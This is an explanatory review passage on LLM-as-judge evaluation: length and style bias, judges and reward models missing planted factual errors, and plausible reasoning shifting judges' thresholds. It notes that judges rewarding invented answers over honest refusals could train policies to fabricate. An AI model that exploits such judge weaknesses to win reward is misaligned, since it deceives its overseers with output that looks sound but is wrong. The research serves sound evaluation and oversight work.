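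Doubling the length of the worse answers raised the error rate by 32 points on average. The increase disappeared once the researchers shortened the answers again. The effect was much larger than that of CALM's padding, but the judges were smaller and the questions were different.

The mixed rewriting raised errors by about 21 points, and cutting the extra text reduced that increase to 2 points. The researchers conclude that length isn't the main reason for the increase, since some of it remained. Their figures could equally support the opposite conclusion, because cutting the text removed nine-tenths of the increase.

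Neither conclusion is secure, because cutting an answer also removes its end, where it often states its conclusion, and a judge may mark it down for stopping halfway. The remaining 2 points could then understate the effect of the content. The researchers did not run this test on JudgeBench because they expected cutting to interfere with the judges' verdicts there.

Rewriting an answer within a fixed length avoids the problem of missing endings. JudgeBench-Pro nearly does this, with rewritten answers that average 488 tokens, only 8.4% more than the originals. Judges still made many more errors on them, which suggests that content matters even when length hardly changes. But the filter also contributed to that increase, and the researchers don't separate its effect from that of the rewriting.

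When two answers are the same length, a judge can't be favoring one for its length, but it could still favor the one that makes more claims. For example, one 200-token answer might make three claims and another fifteen.

### When the reference label favours the longer answer

Any count of a judge's errors depends on the labels that define the right verdict. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "No", but the annotator preferred a long reply that discusses the topic without answering. The benchmark would then mark a judge wrong for picking "No" and right for picking the long reply. With enough such labels, the benchmark would understate judges' bias toward length, and a judge trained on those labels would learn that bias.

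Feng and colleagues give reasons to expect labels of this kind. Annotators may overlook subtle errors in long, complex answers, or favour an answer that confirms a false belief. In their test, twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 questions, and different students saw the same pair in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 15% of pairs when the answers came from models of differing ability, and on 33% when both answers came from the same model. These conflicts show that human labels are noisy, but not that the noise favours longer answers.

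Noisy labels may also harm judges trained on them. Feng and colleagues found that JudgeLRM-3B, a small specialised judge, gave conflicting verdicts on 76% of the harder pairs, compared with 69% for its general-purpose base model. They blame biases in the training data. But the larger JudgeLRM-7B gave conflicting verdicts less often than its own base model, 64% compared with 82%, so the data can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that the smaller model was less able to cope with noisy examples.

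In *BiasScope*, two small models made more errors on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Mistral's error rate rose from 14.3 to 20.6% and Llama 3.1's from 21.5 to 23.2%. When a teacher model first rewrote the training data to appeal to the biases it had found, the error rates after training were 13.3 and 20.3%, slightly lower than with no training. The researchers suspect that the original preferences were misleading. They didn't test whether those preferences favoured longer answers, so length is only one possible cause of the extra errors.

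Benchmarks with objectively correct answers are less exposed to this problem, so the JudgeBench results on elaboration are harder to dismiss than results based on people's preferences. Even so, the check on final answers found that 40 of the 610 supposedly wrong originals matched the correct answer, so a judge that preferred one of those 40 may not have made a mistake.

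## How often do judges miss factual errors in fluent answers?

Judges often miss small factual errors but rarely miss blatant ones, so no single miss rate describes them. In an early test with GPT-4, correct answers beat answers with one minor error only about 60% of the time, and answers with three major errors about 97% of the time. Judges from late 2025 deducted an average of more than five points out of ten from answers with a planted error. The miss rate also depends on how the experimenters made the errors, and in at least one case the apparent misses came from broken test material.

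### Planting an error

Researchers can't count missed errors unless they know where the errors are. JudgeBench shows the difficulty, since some of its supposedly wrong answers turned out to match the correct one. Planting an error reduces this doubt because the experimenter knows what changed:

1. Take an answer that someone has checked, such as "Sunlight takes a little over eight minutes to reach the Earth."
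2. Insert one known mistake ("eight seconds") and keep the length, tone and layout the same.
3. Confirm that the new answer is wrong and reads as well as the old one.
4. Have the judge grade both versions without telling it that anything has changed.
5. Compare the grades. In pointwise scoring, the result is the drop in score. In a pairwise comparison, it is how often the judge picks the original.

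If adding an error to an answer doesn't change its grade, the judge either missed the error or gave it no weight. The experimenter can then ask the judge directly whether the answer contains an error. If the judge answers no, it probably missed the error. A yes is harder to interpret, because the question may prompt the judge to check facts it skipped while grading.

Judges also have to be asked the direct question about the unaltered answers. Suppose one judge reports a mistake in 80 of 100 altered answers and 70 of 100 sound ones, while another reports a mistake in 60 of the altered answers and 5 of the sound ones. The first judge misses fewer errors, but only because it reports mistakes in most answers, sound or not. The second has better discriminability, meaning it is better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

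### Wrong answers against short or ungrammatical ones

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared wrong answers with correct answers that had other flaws. They chose 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each, covering six kinds of answer at lengths of about 100 and 50 words. Minor errors were mainly invented names or wrong numbers, while major errors were false facts and bad advice. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited those that lacked the intended flaw.

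GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared every pair of versions in both orders, which makes 5,280 comparisons (12 × 11 × 40). Crowd workers judged the same pairs, and 20 better-qualified annotators, whom the paper calls experts, judged a sample of 200.

Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. If two versions have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B, counting a tie as half a win, is

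E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Equal ratings give an expected win rate of 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which GPT-4 judged accuracy alone.

| Version of the answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 | 1200 |
| One minor error, long | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 | 1120 |
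| About three minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 | 993 |
| About three major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 | 794 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 | 1158 |
| Correct with spelling errors, long | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 | 1139 |
| Correct with bad grammar, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 | 1018 |

GPT-4's overall ratings imply that the long correct answer would score 60% against a version with one minor error, 83% against one with three minor errors and 97% against one with three major errors. These percentages are estimates rather than direct counts because each rating combines a version's results against all the others.

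GPT-4 was much less reliable when the correct answer had a visible flaw. A long answer with three minor errors would score about 65% against a short correct one. An answer with three major errors would score about 63% against a correct answer with bad grammar.

The prompt partly explains this, since it listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail as criteria. Wu and Aji read GPT-4's explanations and found that it sometimes detected several major errors in an answer but still preferred it to a short correct one, because other qualities outweighed the errors. When the judges missed the errors, they often favoured the flawed answer.

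In GPT-4's ratings for accuracy alone, the short correct answer would score 72% against the long one with three minor errors, even though GPT-4 preferred the long one overall. So GPT-4 had noticed enough of the errors to rank the answers properly on accuracy, but gave the errors too little weight in its overall verdicts.

With a single minor error, however, the correct answer's expected score was 61% when GPT-4 judged only accuracy, almost the same as before, so most of these errors probably went unnoticed. As a rough model, if GPT-4 always preferred the correct answer when it noticed an error and otherwise split its verdicts evenly, it noticed 2 × 0.61 − 1, or about 23%, of the single minor errors. The same calculation gives 82% for answers with three major errors and 53% for answers with three minor errors. The latter is about what three independent chances of 23% would produce (1 − 0.77³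 = 54%).

Style still affected GPT-4's verdicts on accuracy. An answer with one minor factual error would score about 64% against a correct answer with bad grammar.

Human raters were not a better standard in this study. Crowd workers rated the answer with three major errors higher than the short correct answer. Even when asked only about accuracy, they rated short answers with three major errors almost as highly as short correct ones. The experts did better, but their ratings imply that the long correct answer would score 83% against the one with three major errors, compared with 97% for GPT-4.

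These figures are less precise than those from a strict planted-error test, because GPT-4 wrote each version separately instead of changing one fact in a finished answer. In the printed example about stress, the correct answer recommends regular exercise, while the version with minor errors mentions tennis, yoga, running a marathon and a meditation teacher called John Zen. An invented name makes an answer more specific as well as wrong, so some of GPT-4's preference for wrong answers may have been a preference for specific detail.

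### Chaotic reasoning is easy to catch

CALM's fallacy-oversight test seems to show a far worse failure. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in each pair of the fact-related set, keeping its conclusion but making its reasoning "completely chaotic and incorrect". The judges then compared each pair again. Ye and colleagues report robustness rates from 0.917 for ChatGPT to 0.985 for Claude-3.5. If these rates have their usual meaning, the judges kept their original choice at least nine times out of ten despite the corrupted reasoning.

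The appendix describes the opposite way of counting, in which a changed verdict is correct because the other answer is now better. On this reading, the judges rejected the chaotic answer in 92 to 98.5% of pairs.

The second reading fits the other results much better. GLM-4 has a rate of 0.979 on this test, but its consistency rate on the unaltered pairs is 0.970. If 0.979 were the share of unchanged verdicts, ruining the reasoning would have changed fewer verdicts than asking the judge again. In another CALM test, rewriting the better answer in a sad tone changed 66 to 74% of verdicts for five of the six judges. It's hard to believe that a sad tone would change more verdicts than incoherent reasoning.

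CALM probably shows that judges are good at catching this kind of flaw. This is much easier than finding a wrong date, because the instruction asked for reasoning that was as convoluted as possible, which affected the whole answer. A judge could reject the answer as confusing without identifying any false step. The comparison answer was also factually correct and coherent enough to win easily.

The test doesn't measure factual errors either, since GPT-4-Turbo was told to preserve the factual content and the conclusion. A judge that passes it may still accept a false statement in a clear explanation.

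### Large score drops from late-2025 judges

Gao and colleagues tested more recent judges with pointwise scoring. They took their questions from Chen and colleagues' dataset for *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), an early study of what Chen's team called misinformation oversight. The dataset has 142 questions, each with one clean answer and four altered ones. Gao and colleagues kept the 50 questions whose answers GPT-4o scored highest, then had GPT-4o write new altered versions of each clean answer, including one with a factual error.

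| Judge | Clean answers | With a factual error | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.12 | 4.00 | 5.12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.20 | 3.38 | 5.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.96 | 3.22 | 5.74 |

Extra words lowered scores far less. GPT-4o gave the wordier answers an average of 8.78, only 0.34 below the clean ones. When these judges detected an error, they clearly weighted it heavily.

These averages don't rule out frequent misses, though. GPT-4o's 4.00 could mean that every wrong answer got a 4, or that some got a 1 and others kept a high score. Because the lowest possible score is 1, at most (4.00 − 1) ÷ (9.12 − 1), or 37%, of wrong answers could have kept GPT-4o's usual score of 9.12 for a clean answer. The limit is 29% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The true shares could be much lower, even zero.

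GPT-4o's average score also fell when an answer included an incorrect or irrelevant reference, to 3.94, slightly lower than for a factual error. The judge may have treated a false reference as a factual error, or marked down anything that looked unreliable.

One part of the procedure doesn't fit the results. Gao and colleagues report that GPT-4o rescored each altered answer, and that they kept only versions that scored at least 9 and sent the rest back for improvement. If that filter had applied to the factual errors, the test would have contained only errors that GPT-4o missed, and the average score should have been close to 9, not 4. The factual errors may have been exempt, or the filter may have used a different prompt. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether the errors were unusually subtle or obvious.

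The choice of questions probably made the task easier. GPT-4o had already given the clean answer to each question a very high score, so it may have had good information on the subjects. A judge without that information is less likely to catch an error.

### Errors that a source text exposes

A judge doesn't need to know a subject if the relevant facts are in front of it. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of answers based on source texts such as search results, news and medical documents. The judge has to apply four criteria in a fixed order:

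1. If one answer declines to respond, decide whether the source justifies that.
2. If both answers respond, prefer the one that the source supports.
3. If both are equally supported, prefer the more complete one.
4. If they are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and consistent accuracy is the share of pairs where it chooses correctly both times. Random guessing scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%.

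OpenAI's o1 had the highest average, at 55.3%. The average covers eight sets of pairs, and only two of them directly compare a supported answer with an unsupported one, so it doesn't show that o1 missed 45% of factual errors. The average is low partly because o1 scored 15.3% on conciseness for questions and 27.0% for summaries. The table shows consistent accuracy, in percent, on the sets that matter most for factual errors.

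| Judge | Unsupported claims in answers | Unsupported claims in summaries | Invented answer against a justified refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4 | 59.2 | 48.4 |
| o3-mini | 76.4 | 58.0 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 60.8 | 54.8 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.6 | 42.4 | 22.8 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.2 | 70.4 | 20.4 |

Judges did worse on summaries than on answers to questions, possibly in part because the errors had different origins. The summary pairs came from real model outputs that people had checked for errors, while many of the question pairs used wrong answers that a model had written on purpose. Deliberate errors may be more obvious than those that models make while trying to be accurate. If so, tests with planted errors understate how often judges miss ordinary mistakes. The summaries also had much longer sources, averaging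 1,754 tokens compared with 414 for the questions, so the judges had more text to check.

Length probably doesn't explain the wrong choices in these two sets. For questions, supported answers averaged 99 tokens and unsupported answers averaged 101. For summaries, the averages were 97 and 91.

MiniCheck, a seven-billion-parameter model built to detect unsupported claims, nearly matched o1 on questions and beat it by 11 points on summaries. The available evidence was therefore enough for even a small model to catch more of those errors.

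Xu and colleagues also checked whether the judges chose correctly for the right reason. They had GPT-4o read the explanations that six open models, not including o1, gave for their correct verdicts. Counting only verdicts based on the intended criterion lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Judges relied on the wrong criterion mostly when they were supposed to assess completeness or conciseness. When they correctly rejected an unsupported answer, the lack of support was usually their reason.

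The wrong verdicts here are therefore more likely to come from missed errors than those in Wu and Aji's first experiment. The instruction put factual support ahead of completeness, so a judge that noticed an unsupported claim had little reason to let extra detail outweigh it. Some judges may still have ignored this order of priority, since they did slightly better overall when the prompt gave only the relevant criterion.

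Judges also often fail to prefer an honest refusal to an invented answer when the source doesn't contain the answer. o1 consistently preferred the refusal in only 48.4% of these pairs, although when the source did contain the answer, it correctly preferred a real answer to a refusal in 96.0%. Skywork-70B, a model specialised in judging, scored 11.2% and 82.4%. A judge that always favours a substantive response would score 0% and 100%, so these judges lean towards substantive responses even when the source doesn't support them. A policy trained with such a judge could get more reward for inventing an answer than for saying that the source doesn't contain one.

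These judges date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may do better. This benchmark also counts any unsupported claim as a fault, even if a summary adds a true fact that its source never mentions.

### When the error was never there

Asking a model to write wrong answers doesn't guarantee that it will. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes how a flawed test set produced a convincing but false result. Ballı asked a DeepSeek model to write a faithful and a contradictory answer about each of 500 Turkish passages, then had three judges compare them. One judge, GLM-5.2, appeared to do far worse in Turkish than in English, scoring about 0.64 in Turkish and 0.96 in English.

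The paper calls this measure selection accuracy, but its methods section defines the selection score as how often a judge makes the same choice when the answers are labelled A and B as when they are labelled 1 and 2. With either meaning, the gap seemed reliable, since it appeared in a first test of 50 items and remained with 500. GLM scored 1.00 on answers written by Gemini but 0.61 on a set written by DeepSeek, which seemed to show that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's answers in particular.

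Ballı then read the answers. The program had limited them to five tokens, the same limit it used for verdicts, so DeepSeek's answers broke off after a few words. In 81.0% of the items, the supposedly wrong answer was the start of a conversational phrase such as "Of course". In another 12.2% it was an exact copy of the supposedly correct answer, and in the remaining 6.8% it was some other fragment, so no item had a usable wrong answer. With a higher limit, GLM's selection score rose from 0.61 to 1.00, and its accuracy at choosing the factual answer from 0.845 to 0.99.

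The most serious problem for a count of missed errors is answers that were supposed to contain a planted error but are unchanged copies of the original. Suppose 12 of 100 answers are such copies and a judge catches the errors in the other 88. The judge should give the 12 copies their original grades, but the experimenter would count them as misses and record a miss rate of 12%.

A planted error can also be too easy to find. After Ballı fixed the test, GLM scored nearly perfectly, perhaps because it was given the passage that the wrong answer was written to contradict. A test like this can confirm that a judge catches plain contradictions, but it can't rank good judges or estimate how often they miss subtle errors.

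The edit may also change more than the fact. If a model rewrites a whole paragraph to insert one mistake, the judge may react to the new tone, as CALM's judges did to sad answers. A smaller edit can introduce a contradiction. If "eight minutes" becomes "eight seconds" in an answer that later gives the time as 500 seconds, a judge could notice the mismatch without knowing anything about light. A useful control is to have the same model rewrite the answer without adding an error. If the grade falls by the same amount, the error didn't cause the drop.

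Some of these faults are easy to detect. Ballı wrote a program to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, but made it skip some of the changes at random. It skipped 20, and comparing each sentence with its original identified all of them. This check works because the program is supposed to make a specific change, but it can't show that the change made the sentence false. For example, replacing "150 million kilometres" with "149.6 million kilometres" changes the text, but both are acceptable figures for the distance to the Sun.

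When a model writes the wrong answers freely, there is no specific edit to verify, so someone has to read a sample. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each combination of writer, language and prompt before calculating any results. If a share p of the items is faulty, the number needed to find at least one with probability C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

To have a 99% chance of including at least one faulty item, a sample needs 13 items when 30% are faulty and 44 when 10% are. A sample of 20 would therefore catch a widespread failure like the one Ballı describes but could easily miss a rare one. Ballı also recommends reporting the average length of the generated answers, the share that copy the correct answer, and the share that are fragments or begin with a conversational phrase. The thresholds come from one author's experience with one test set, but the checks take little effort.

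### A miss doesn't show that detail caused it

Even when a planted error is valid, a judge may miss it in a long, detailed answer for several reasons. The judge may not have learned the correct fact, in which case it would also accept "About eight seconds" on its own. It may have learned the fact but not check the answer against it, or the surrounding detail may distract it. Detailed answers also tend to go with complex questions, on which judges may make more mistakes anyway.

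These explanations are easy to confuse in ContextualJudgeBench's results. For pairs with the longest source texts, the mean consistent accuracy of six strong judges fell from 64% when the answers averaged no more than 32 tokens to 21% when they averaged more than 256. But the longest answers were concentrated in the question set that tests conciseness, where the worse answers averaged 281 tokens and almost every judge did badly. Much of the fall may reflect judges' tendency to choose the longer answer rather than missed errors in long answers.

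Wu and Aji's short and long versions allow a fairer comparison. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it rated the longer version of a correct answer 42 points higher than the shorter one. For answers with one minor error, the gap was 104 points. Extra length therefore seems to have helped the answers with an error more, as it would if the added text hid the error. But one mistake is a larger part of a 50-word answer than of a 100-word answer, so a judge could reasonably rate the shorter one less accurate even if it noticed the mistake in both.

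## Does added detail cause judges to miss errors?

Added detail makes many judges accept more wrong answers, but in the largest controlled test they accepted more right answers too. On average those judges became more lenient, with no clear change in how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The clearest drop in that ability came in an experiment where judges read a strong model's reasoning alongside its short answers. Neither experiment buried an error inside a long answer, so it is still unclear whether the surrounding detail would make judges miss it.

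### Four versions of one answer

Suppose a judge rejects a short wrong answer but accepts a long one with the same mistake. The detail may have hidden the mistake, or the judge may accept long answers more readily, right or wrong. To tell which, experimenters need four versions of an answer to the same question.

| | Plain | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Right | "A little over eight minutes." | The same answer plus a paragraph about the Sun |
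| Wrong | "About eight seconds." | The same answer plus the same paragraph |

Adding the same paragraph of detail to right and wrong answers tests whether the judge misses more errors when there is more detail, and what the detail does when there is no error to miss. The paragraph has to fit both answers equally well. If the question is how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, a paragraph that gives the distance to the Sun and the speed of light exposes the wrong answer and supports the right one, so it changes the evidence as well as the amount of text.

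Most of the experiments on padding and attractive rewriting cover only half of this table. CALM padded only the worse answers, and the teacher model in *BiasScope* rewrote only the wrong ones. Wu and Aji used all four versions, but GPT-4 wrote each one separately, so the long and short answers also differed in content.

Even with all four versions, comparing raw percentages can mislead. A judge that accepts 95% of plain right answers can't accept many more when detail is added, but it can accept many more wrong ones. A general preference for detail would then look like a specific failure to catch errors.

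### Discriminability and threshold

In signal detection theory, each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that the answer is wrong. Wrong answers give more evidence on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The judge flags an answer as wrong when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The hit rate H is the share of wrong answers the judge flags, and the false alarm rate F is the share of right answers it flags.

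Discriminability: d' = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.2) = −0.84. A d' of 0 means the judge flags right and wrong answers equally often. A positive c means the judge needs more evidence before it flags anything, so it is more lenient. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study when language models decide to act, and refers to d' as "sensitivity" and c as "criterion".

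The next table uses invented numbers to compare a judge's results on plain answers with two possible results on detailed ones. Half of the answers are wrong.

| Answers | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Detailed, judge only more lenient | 60% | 8% | 76% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Detailed, judge worse at telling them apart | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.29 |

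The judge misses 40% of the errors in both detailed cases, twice as many as before. When false alarms drop to 8%, d' barely changes, and a developer could recover most of the lost hits by making the judge stricter. When false alarms stay at 20%, d' falls to about 1.10. Making the judge stricter would then catch more errors, but it would also reject more right answers than the judge did originally.

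In the last row, c rises even though the judge flags the same number of right answers. The formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two groups, and that midpoint moves when the groups get closer together. A change in c is therefore easiest to interpret when d' stays the same.

The formulas also assume that the evidence for both groups follows normal curves with the same spread. They can't distinguish a judge that has lowered its standards from one that sees every detailed answer as slightly better, because raising the apparent quality of every answer by the same amount has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Researchers also can't assume that a setting affects only one measure, since *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, changed both.

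### Reward models and subtle errors

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to vary correctness and style independently in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models. For chat questions, they used a prompting attack to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its answers, and people checked that the errors were there. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one right and one wrong. A fourth set of prompts dealt with safety.

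Each right and wrong answer comes in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and other formatting. The short chat answers average 40 tokens. The detailed plain ones average 351 when right and 406 when wrong. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question, which the benchmark groups into three scores:

- Easy: the right answer has the more elaborate style.
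- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

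Skywork had the highest overall average of nearly 40 models, yet it did slightly worse than guessing on hard pairs and was right on only 28.4% of those in mathematics. SOLAR showed the opposite pattern and seems to have rated plainer answers higher.

In one example, a subtle error barely lowered a reward model's score. The model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence, with a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66.

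These results don't show that the extra words hid the error, because the reward model had barely penalized it in the short version. More generally, a large gap between easy and hard scores may arise because the reward model adds a bonus to every elaborate answer or because it overlooks errors in elaborate answers. Comparing accuracy when both answers are short with accuracy when both are detailed would help distinguish these causes, but the normal score averages the two accuracies.

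Nemotron scores correctness and verbosity separately, which should reduce the influence of length on its correctness scores. Liu and colleagues found that these correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety set. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. So at least some of the model's misjudgments came from failing to detect subtle errors, whatever the style of the answer.

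All these scores are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current reward models. The benchmark is still in use. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which tries to remove biases from reward models, groups pairs into the same easy and hard splits.

### Showing judges the reasoning behind an answer

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested ten judges on short answers, with and without the reasoning that led to them. Four models wrote the answers, using up to 500 questions from each of two factual datasets (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (GSM8K and MATH500).

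The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without explanation. An "uncertain" verdict counts as a rejection here, although the judge may have had doubts without detecting an error.

Tu and colleagues divide the judges into weak ones, such as the smaller Qwen and Llama models, and strong ones (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). On Natural Questions, seeing Qwen3-8B's reasoning made weak judges accept many more of its answers, while most strong judges became more selective. When Qwen3-8B was itself the judge and saw the reasoning, it accepted 88% of the answers, though only 23% were right. In 34% of all cases, the reasoning led it to accept a wrong answer it had otherwise rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in only 0.6% of cases, and in 16.6% the reasoning led it to reject a wrong answer it had otherwise accepted.

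Tu and colleagues don't report d', but it can be calculated from their figures. They give mistaken verdicts as shares of all answers, so the share wrongly accepted first has to be divided by the share of answers that were wrong, and the share wrongly rejected by the share that were right. The table covers Natural Questions, and each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Answers written by | Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
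|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.02 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.73 → 1.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.49 → 1.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.88 → 1.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 77% → 9% | 26% → 2% | 1.39 → 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 83% → 13% | 6% → 3% | 2.50 → 0.68 |
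| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 82% → 6% | 22% → 2% | 1.71 → 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% → 37% | 8% → 22% | 2.59 → 0.42 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use reasoning to judge better. When shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning, Claude's verdicts matched the truth 84.0% of the time, up from 75.8%, and DeepSeek's matched 76.2% of the time, up from 63.4%. But d' didn't rise for either judge. Both became stricter, which raised their accuracy because 77% of the answers were wrong. The same change would have lowered their accuracy if most of the answers had been right. The small drops in d' are weak evidence that the judges got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the false alarm rates are based on only the 116 right answers out of 500.

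The results for DeepSeek's reasoning are much harder to explain by chance or a threshold shift. When it also read the reasoning, Claude rejected fewer wrong answers and more right ones, which a change of threshold alone could not produce. GPT-4o rejected 83% of the wrong answers when it saw them alone, but only 13% when it also read the reasoning. It rejected fewer right answers too, but that drop was far too small to offset the additional errors it missed.

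Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong. They didn't test this directly, and the finding depends on one dataset. They also tested DeepSeek's answers on GSM8K, but only 22 of the 500 were wrong, too few to measure discriminability well.

An easy dataset such as GSM8K can also make a judge look better than it is. When Qwen3-8B judged answers from its own model, seeing the reasoning raised its agreement with the truth from 75% to 95%, because it stopped rejecting right answers, which were 94% of the total. But it also accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning. On a harder set of 140 answers to MATH500 problems, the same judge accepted 59 of the 70 wrong answers with reasoning and 37 without.

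A model's reasoning can contain clues that its answer is wrong. Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, when the reference answer was 1957. Its reasoning mentioned that some sources might give 1957, a clue that a judge shown only "1958" didn't have. Reasoning can also build coherently on an early mistake. On another question, Qwen3-8B named the wrong woman as the girl in a Green Day video, then supported the name with an invented connection to the band.

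To see what kind of text matters, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as one about the length of the Earth's orbit. Almost every judge then accepted fewer answers, the opposite of what would be expected if extra facts simply made reasoning more convincing. With the statements at the beginning, acceptance fell from 91.0% to 61.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o. It fell less when the statements were at the end, where GPT-4o accepted 39.2%.

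This penalty also affected right answers. In that experiment, 44.8% of the answers were right, so GPT-4o must have rejected at least 59% of those right answers when the irrelevant facts came first. Replacing some of the facts with false statements usually lowered acceptance further, but rejections didn't consistently rise with the number of false statements.

### Plausible explanations mostly shift the threshold

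Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured discriminability and threshold directly. They tested 14 judges that can read images as well as text. Each judge saw an image, a question and a short answer, and gave the answer one of four labels, ranging from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The experimenters varied only the text beside the answer.

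The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause mistakes. The answers to 96 of them are wrong, and the other 84 are right. GPT-5.4 mini wrote explanations of 80 to 100 words in several forms. A plain explanation justifies the answer after the fact, and a chain of thought is the reasoning the model wrote while answering. The persuasive arguments use 41 techniques, from expert endorsement to threats.

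There were also two controls: a generic passage about "key visual elements" with nothing specific to the question, and a chain of thought from a different question in the same field. The table shows averages over the 14 judges. The last column reverses the sign Cai and colleagues give c, so a positive change means more lenient.

| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in d' | Change in c |
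|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% | +0.04 | +0.39 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | +0.09 | +0.45 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | +0.06 | +0.39 |
| Generic passage | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| Reasoning from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.05 | −0.95 |

Plausible explanations made the average judge miss more errors but also reject fewer right answers, so its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') stayed about the same. The share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell by about 13 points, but overall accuracy fell by less than two, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, so accuracy alone barely shows the change.

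Judges also reversed confident verdicts. When a plausible explanation was added, they accepted 36 to 39% of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" when the answers were shown alone. With the generic passage, they accepted only 10%, which suggests roughly how many verdicts might change without any specific support for the answer.

These results call for caution, partly because the judges had little discriminability to lose. Without explanations, their average d' was only about 0.6, and several judges were below 0.3. The four judges with the highest initial d' (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) all lost between 0.03 and 0.29 with chain-of-thought explanations. This could be a real effect that the weaker judges' results hide in the average, or it could be regression to the mean, since judges with unusually good results in one test tend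 to do a little worse in the next. With only 180 items, the uncertainty range for the average change in d' with chains of thought runs from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.31.

A second set of 240 items, about objects in photographs, is less open to this objection. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of its wrong answers and 13.7% of its right ones, a d' of about 1.7. With plain explanations, the rates fell to 57.5% and 4.0%, a d' of about 1.9. These d' values come from averaged rates, so individual judges may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the averages show no overall loss on these questions, where the judges could tell them apart to begin with.

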